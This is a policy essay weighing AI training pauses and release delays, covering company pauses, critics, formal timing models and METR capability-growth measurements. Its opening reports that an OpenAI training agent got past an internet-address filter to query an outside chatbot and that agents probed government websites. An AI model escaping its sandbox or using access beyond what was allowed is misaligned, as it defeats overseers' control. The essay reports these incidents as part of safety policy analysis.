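OpenAI has already paused training at least twice. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it didn't restart its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust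 of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and assigned pretraining researchers to work on safeguards, Axios reported. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Safety experts welcomed the two companies' changes, but some told Fortune (2026) that more was needed.

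These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its training for weeks and stay in business. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken out of their restrictions, which is too late if the first serious failure is also the worst.

A conditional pause is meant to avoid this by setting the trigger in advance. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for this kind of pause in 2023. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy also included one, requiring the company to pause training temporarily if its models' growth outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. A company that commits early decides before it knows how much money the next model would bring in, and it can keep training while its models are still safe.

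The weakness is that the company can change the rule. PC Gamer reported that Anthropic removed the explicit commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its policy in 2026. The article's headline gave the reason that pausing was pointless while everyone else raced ahead. Pachocki's limits would be a conditional pause shared by several companies, which would answer that complaint only if the companies agreed to it.

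In June Anthropic called for a temporary slowdown. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reported that Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of AI companies, dismissed the call as "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining is harder to dismiss as rhetoric, because the company didn't wait for its rivals to do the same.

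### Stopping altogether

Some critics think a slower race is still far too dangerous. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. A driver who can't see the edge should stop, but Häggström thinks Amodei has only offered to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous models. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with older models during each wait.

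Amodei would probably accept some of this, as he calls the 14-day rule an experiment and a "first small step". Lifland also sees value in a company practising a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary, but he agrees with Häggström that the company should go much further. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Mills reported that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also want to stop training new models.

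Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he wouldn't, competition with China isn't his main objection.

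Much of the disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI helping with the research. By his estimate, a 90-day waiting period is far too short, and 180 days wouldn't be enough either.

### Can outsiders verify a delay?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay had happened, since outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see the day training begins. Anthropic did give some evidence in its share prospectus. On 26 October, a month before the essay, it told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic rescheduled something. Investors still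 can't tell whether the company would have been ready to start pretraining in November.

The 14-day wait is harder to verify because it depends on what staff use a model for. Suppose a researcher asks the new model to improve the software that grades answers in reinforcement learning. Better grading could make the next model safer, more capable or both. Anthropic decides whether this counts as safety work, and so whether the wait applies.

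Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether a training run had started and ask what a model was doing in the meantime. Mowshowitz thought the commitment was excellent, but he reports that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who can't see the most secret research will have trouble judging whether it is safety work.

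### Would regulation protect the leaders?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, Freedom Bunker reported.

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, telling critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

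This is a good reply for the waiting period, because a start-up that trains a model behind the frontier could use it for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait. It is weaker for compulsory testing and audits, because a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same requirements with fewer staff. Le Pogam's worry about officials is also reasonable after the unexplained order against Fable in June. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, so that decisions are not arbitrary or secretive.

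### If rivals or China don't follow

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Amodei's September essay had not persuaded every company to slow its releases. Amodei relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which other companies copy practices that attract employees and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. This may have some effect, and OpenAI did match the commitment to embedded evaluators. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model by six weeks, so OpenAI's decision doesn't show that rivals will copy the delay.

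China is a harder problem for Amodei's plan. In his November essay, he wrote that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An extra year or two would use up that lead unless something slowed China too. He proposes restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, particularly because a Chinese company that caught up might not be able to push the frontier much further.

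Lifland concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China because no plausible US lead would provide the years he thinks necessary. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down.

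## Formal models of when to deploy

Proposed delays range from Anthropic's 14 days to Lifland's many years. A formal model can show which inputs matter and whether a small change in one would change the answer, but we can't use it to determine who is right, because nobody knows the inputs' values.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics sometimes do. The condition is ordinary mortality, which kills about 170,000 people a day and which a superintelligence might largely cure. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

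Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Never launching gives 40 years, and launching gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400. Launching therefore gives people more expected life if

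(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This number is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also treats a year added to a very long life as worth as much as a year added to a short one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his later versions allow for this.

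Bostrom's 97% figure doesn't justify releasing a company's next chatbot early, because the figure rests on a gain of 1,360 years of life, which a chatbot doesn't offer. A company that withholds an intermediate model and continues training doesn't necessarily delay the medical benefits. In Bostrom's models, people die waiting only if superintelligence itself launches later.

### Waiting while safety improves

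Bostrom then supposes that safety research makes the launch less dangerous over time. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀ exp(−*rt*). Expected life-years from a launch at time *t* are

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

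The part before the plus sign is the life people get while they wait. The rest is life after launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The condition is easier to understand when rearranged. It is worth waiting a little longer whenever

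*rp* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is how much the launch risk falls in a year. The right side is roughly the chance that someone who would have survived the launch dies during that year instead.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best wait before launch under a wide range of assumptions. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if research cuts it by 90% a year. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because too many people would die during the wait for too little extra safety. Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but moderate progress.

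### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope the lessons carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. After that, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for another year, and more slowly from then on. The risk therefore roughly halves in the first 16 months after AGI arrives. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause between AGI's arrival and its launch is 9.4 months, and if it starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best policy at either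 level of risk would be what Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means having AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years before launching it.

This only partly supports continuing to train while holding back release. During Bostrom's pause, researchers study the system they are about to launch and increase its capabilities slowly. A developer that spent the pause training a much stronger successor would launch a different system from the one it had studied. Bostrom's assumption of a burst of progress is also plausible but untested, and he has no measurements behind the 70%.

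The best pause gets shorter if the world becomes more dangerous during it, for instance because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons. In the scenario above, doubling the death rate once AGI exists cuts the best pause from 9.4 months to 3.6.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how risky the system is and researchers test it repeatedly. The best policy is then a rule for what to do after each result, with no fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by a year and a half and lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly. People are better off with testing in both scenarios. But as Bostrom says, tests are worth much less if the people in charge ignore the results.

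### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom doesn't think his models support any particular policy, partly because a real pause could be much worse than an ideal one. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If governments exempt national security work, development may move into military programmes with less oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, capability may jump when it ends, and society will have had no practice with intermediate AI systems. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

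He is more comfortable with a leading company using up some of its own lead to pause. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the lead is only a few months. The optimal pauses in his tables often last more than a year, so a company acting alone might not be able to pause for that long.

### Counting people who aren't born yet

The main criticism of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is that it leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter called the calculation technically correct but almost irrelevant to policy, and expected people to quote it as a vague argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral stance as the correct one, all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible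 view and so is worth working out separately.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about whether he will live to 65, so concern for people already alive can also be a reason to object to haste.

Leaving out future people greatly shortens the best delay. Suppose the risk at launch starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year. Bostrom's formula, which leaves them out, gives a best delay of about eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19%. If instead only humanity's survival matters, and each year of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of extinction from some other cause, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%.

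*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) uses a model of this second kind. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even larger risks. This is worrying if a small group of older people decides when to launch.

### Learning with time and learning through use

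Bostrom's models treat safety as something researchers produce. Economists have studied a different reason to wait, which is that society may learn whether a technology is harmful. Their conclusions depend on how society learns this.

Two economists at MIT, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may or may not lead to a disaster. Let *μ* be the probability that it will, and *λ* the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming. As long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic:

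d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

For example, if *μ* starts at 50% and *λ* is 0.2 a year, *μ* falls to 27% after five quiet years, even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that *μ* can fall without use, and defend this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster:

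*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη*[*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

Here *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are their growth rates. *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* how much damage it does there after a disaster, and *ρ* how heavily people discount the future. *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back after a disaster. The case for waiting comes from irreversibility, because if sectors could always switch back, *η* would be zero, the right side would vanish, and every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive.

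Faster progress can make waiting more attractive, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's quality. Suppose the new technology produces 10% more than the old one, a disaster would do damage worth one and a half times the new technology's output, and there is an even chance of being unable to switch back. Suppose also that *λ* is 0.1, the discount rate is 5% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. A sector should then wait until *μ* falls below 3.3% if the new technology grows at 3% a year, or below 2.3% if it grows at 4%.

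The technology in this model improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the model is unusually close to a policy of continuing to train while delaying use. The result favours delay, but it leaves out two of the main objections. In the model, developers can't cause a disaster by using the technology internally, and society learns as much by watching as by using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. If regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they can still improve matters by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely enough. OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber tools are a voluntary version of such a ban.

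Joshua Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, gets a very different result by assuming that regulators learn from real use. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists harms that Gans thinks are hard to assess in a laboratory, such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. If people can discover these harms only by deploying AI, they learn nothing about them by waiting. Faster adoption brings the benefits and reveals the harms sooner. Gans finds that the argument for faster adoption is stronger when adoption is reversible.

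Multiplying *λ* by the share of the economy that uses the technology expresses the difference in Acemoglu and Lensman's notation. If that share is zero, *μ* stays the same however long society waits.

In a simpler example, a technology will be available for ten years. There is a 50% chance that it is harmless and brings a benefit of 10 a year, and a 50% chance that it is harmful and causes a loss of 20 a year. Using it without knowing which is true loses an average of 5 a year.

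- If everyone will know the truth after a year anyway, it is best to wait. Waiting gives an expected 45, because there is a 50% chance of nine good years. Using the technology at once gives 40.
- If people learn the truth only by using the technology for a year, it is best to start at once. That still gives 40, but waiting a year first gives only 35.

Both figures for using the technology at once assume that society can stop using it after discovering the harm. Where people learn only through use, it is better never to start if there is more than a 44% chance that a harmful technology can't be withdrawn.

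A small trial does better than any of these when learning requires use. If a tenth of the economy uses the technology for a year and learns just as much, the expected value is 44.5 when withdrawal is always possible and 35.5 when it never is. This is a good argument for limited release, as long as the trial reveals the harm. A small trial may reveal little about the effect on jobs, which might not be visible until most employers have the technology.

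Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is probably right about some harms, and Gans's about others. Glasswing partners found software flaws without a public release, while ordinary users made the GPT-4o problem obvious. A single release date for all of a model's capabilities will therefore be too late for some purposes and too early for others.

### Two companies racing to release

Unlike these models, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) includes a competitor. The paper is a preprint posted on 31 March 2026. It has not been peer reviewed, and Qi describes it as "preliminary and incomplete".

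In Qi's formal model, two companies each develop an AI model and choose when to release it. The longer a company waits, the better its AI model becomes and the less harm the release does, although both gains slow over time. Profits are worth less the later they come. The first company to release takes more than half the market, 70% in Qi's main example.

Each company would like to wait, but would rather release just before its rival than just after. This makes the release earlier, until going first with a poor model is worth no more than going second with a good one. In the example, that happens at time 0.38, in units that Qi doesn't tie to months or years. The best time for society is 2.64, about seven times as long a wait. By Qi's formulas, the model released at 0.38 has reached only 32% of its potential quality, and releasing it then does about 90 times as much harm as releasing it at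 2.64.

Competition explains most of this. A monopolist indifferent to harm would wait until 2.40 to have a better product to sell. Adding more companies makes the first release even earlier. Qi therefore concludes that a more concentrated industry would be safer, though this is in tension with concerns about concentrated power.

Qi says both companies release at time 0.38, but that doesn't fit the paper's own numbers. A company that releases at the same time as its rival earns about 0.15, but it would earn about 0.21 if it let the rival go first and waited until time 2.40. The numbers are more consistent with one company releasing very early and the other much later.

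Qi argues that if a company has to freeze its model when it announces it, a compulsory waiting period will make companies announce earlier to keep their place in the queue, and the public will get worse models on the same date. But under the stated profit formula, a waiting period reduces the value of going first and the value of going second by the same proportion, so companies would have no reason to announce earlier. Qi asserts in the proof that they would, but doesn't derive it. Until someone repairs this step, the claim is weak evidence against waiting periods.

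Qi adds that a waiting period would improve the released model if companies could keep developing it during the wait. In the earlier arithmetic with *C* and *P*, by contrast, a frozen model was the best case for delay. Qi's conclusion differs because Qi assumes that better models are safer, so more development always reduces harm. Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume that a better technology does more damage when something goes wrong. A model that trains for longer may well make fewer mistakes and also be more useful to a criminal, so each assumption is partly right.

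Qi favors a minimum standard that every model must meet before release. This works in the paper because it treats quality and safety as the same thing and assumes a regulator can measure them. Qi admits that the European Union has struggled to specify such standards in practice.

### From eight months to zero

The case with a 20% starting risk and 10% annual progress shows how fragile a calculated delay can be. Cutting the risk by 10% a year means *r* = 0.105. In Bostrom's formula, the expression in square brackets is then

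0.2 × (0.025 + 0.105)/(0.025 − 0.0007) ≈ 1.07.

The expression's logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. If research cuts the risk by 9% a year instead, *r* is 0.094 and the expression falls to 0.98, which is below 1, so the best delay is zero. The threshold for any delay is about 9.2% a year, and nobody can measure the progress of safety research nearly that precisely.

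The jump matters little in this model. Waiting the full eight months adds only about ten months to an expected 1,120 years of life, so a decision-maker who picks the wrong one of the two options loses very little. Other changes matter far more. Each row of the table changes one assumption and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | Best delay |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Research cuts the risk by 9% a year, not 10% | Zero |
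| The risk starts at 18%, not 20% | Zero |
| Further training raises the risk by 1% a year | Zero |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| Life expectancy after launch is 60 years, not 1,400 | Almost 11 years |
| The death rate while waiting is 0.8% a year, not 2.5% | Almost 11 years |
| Only survival counts, with a 0.1% annual risk from other causes | 29 years |

Bostrom turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. The actual rate is only about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people now alive are not old. Over a short wait, his formula therefore gives about three times as many deaths as would really occur. With the actual rate and the same concern for people now alive, his model favours a wait of almost 11 years.

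The row on further training applies most directly to a developer that keeps training while it withholds a model. Bostrom's formula has no term for this, but one can subtract the rate at which training adds to the risk from the rate at which research reduces it. With his death rate, waiting becomes pointless if training increases the risk by even 1% a year. With the actual death rate, training would have to increase it by about 8% a year, but a developer that builds a far more capable model during the wait could easily exceed that.

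## How far capability grows, and rivals catch up, during a delay

Bostrom's formula requires a figure for how much danger further training adds each year, which nobody has measured. Several groups measure how quickly models become more capable. Their growth rates give a rough idea of how capable a developer's in-house models will be by the end of a delay, but danger may grow at a different rate.

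### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely quoted measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

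The curve has roughly this form:

*p* = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If both figures were exact, *k* would be 1, and the odds of success would simply be *h*/*t*. The same curve would give Mythos a 99% horizon of only about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks.

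A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

### The competing growth rates

A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The usual figure for 2019 to 2025 is 207 days. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for the same period, so some of the apparent speed-up came from the change of tasks. The new tasks raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which makes the measured growth between them faster.

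Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May 2026. The AI Futures Project estimated 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic estimated roughly four. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's published results, lists 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

The newest measurement comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models that METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

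The estimates differ mainly because they start from different dates, and growth sped up around 2024. Someone deciding on a delay today should probably give more weight to estimates based on recent growth, which range from about three months to a little over four.

A second measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining scores on many tests into one number. The best model's score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

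In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five points on the index. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. These rates agree well with METR's recent figures but don't independently confirm them, because the rule comes from the models METR had measured and both measures rely on tests that a computer can mark.

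| Growth rate | Six weeks | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 207 days | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Horizon doubles every four months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Horizon doubles every 3.6 months | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 17 times |
| Index rises 14 points a year | 1.6 points | 4.7 points | 14 points |
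| Index rises 16.4 points a year | 1.9 points | 5.5 points | 16.4 points |

The choice of growth rate hardly matters over six weeks, but over a year the fastest rate gives five times as much growth as the slowest. Anyone who wants to keep training for a year while withholding models therefore needs to know which rate is right.

All these figures describe the company's best internal model at the end of the wait, which may not be the one it releases, and they assume training continues as usual.

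### Faster growth inside Anthropic

Public models may be a poor guide to what a company has in-house. On 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published a report on the company, using data that included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report found that Anthropic's models were improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, as measured by well-specified tests, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The trend became steeper around October 2025.

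Including those internal models makes a big difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks that reading fails once the chart includes the internal models.

If Anthropic's horizon had been doubling every four months before the speed-up, it would double every two months at twice the pace, and would grow fourfold during a four-month delay. Across METR's range, it would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 8 during the same delay.

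Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Naam adds that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the frontier, in which case the frontier itself has recently moved more slowly than Anthropic has.

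The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. Rodriguez reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI and ruled out extra computing power as the main explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. If METR is right, how far capability grows during a delay depends partly on whether the company uses the withheld model for research, whereas the economists' explanation implies that capability would grow quickly even without that use.

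### How good are the measurements?

METR has few very long tasks, and it often doesn't know how long people take to do them. In the set it introduced in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. METR also can't find the best model's limit without tasks that the model fails. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee couldn't tell whether the apparent acceleration that spring was real or a statistical artefact. By May METR was warning that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

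The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but does not change the growth rate.

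ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. Those people would finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR's estimates of recent models' horizons would be too low. Growth would then be faster than METR reports.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. He objects that the human times came from a small, unrepresentative group, and he quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. A computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR agrees that a two-hour task in its set is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

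METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a single figure for a model's horizon is a simplification.

Models do worst where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work.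 None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These failures are less reassuring about hacking than about some other dangers. An attacker can easily check whether a program has broken into a server, which makes hacking unusually similar to METR's tasks. The figures therefore probably describe growth in a model's hacking ability better than growth in its ability to direct research.

### A doubled horizon is not doubled harm

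Even if the horizon were measured perfectly, harm wouldn't grow in step with it. For example, if a four-month delay doubled the 50% horizon on the simple curve for Mythos from 16 hours to 32, harm wouldn't double as a result.

| Length of task for a person | Success before the delay | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 97% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 89% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 33% |
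| 256 hours | 6% | 11% |

The success rate nearly doubles only for tasks far beyond the model's ability, which it still usually fails. Four more months of training make a large difference if the attacks that worry defenders take 64 hours of skilled work, but little difference if they take an hour, because the old model could already do almost all attacks of that length.

How much the better model helps an attacker also depends on whether they can try again after failing. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 33%, someone who can make ten independent attempts unnoticed goes from an 89% to a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone whom the first failure would expose gets only one attempt, so their chance rises from 20% to 33%.

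Attempts often aren't independent, though. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks close to its horizon and failed every time on another third. Retrying doesn't help with a task that a model always fails. A more capable model might complete it at the first attempt, so a longer horizon can help even attackers who are willing to retry many times.

### Naam's case that real work is not speeding up

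Naam doesn't dispute that benchmark scores are growing exponentially, but he argues that AI companies' own records give a better and much less dramatic picture of what models can do. He estimates that models are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from the Epoch index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

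Some of that gap exists because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert already familiar with the work might be up to ten times as fast. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit a curve like METR's, the 50% horizon rises from just under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to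 about 17.

The 80% result requires a long extrapolation, since the success rate wasn't close to 80% on either group of tasks. Still, it is close to Naam's figure, and it suggests that he and METR could both be right, because OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but may have become only slightly more reliable on short ones. Unclear instructions could produce this pattern because they cause failures on short tasks too, and Naam's correction may not fully remove their effect.

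OpenAI cautions that staff may give models different work as the models improve. If researchers hand over harder tasks each month, success rates rise more slowly than ability does. Success rates also vary widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run the models.

Naam has a good case against assuming that a year's delay would leave a company with a model that can run its research unaided, but his case against worrying about a four-month delay is weaker. Even on OpenAI's real tasks, the 50% horizon grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 1.7 in four months, between the slow and middle rates in the table of delays.

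### How long a withheld model stays exclusive

A developer can keep a capability from the public only until somebody else offers it. Epoch estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model four months behind has half the leader's horizon, and one seven months behind has about 30% of it.

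A closed rival can catch up faster. In one of the institute's tests, a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs, within weeks of Mythos Preview first doing so. Anthropic's lead on this test was much shorter than the nine weeks between its announcement of Mythos and Fable 5. OpenAI almost certainly had GPT-5.5 well under way before that announcement, so Anthropic could hardly have kept this ability to itself by being more careful.

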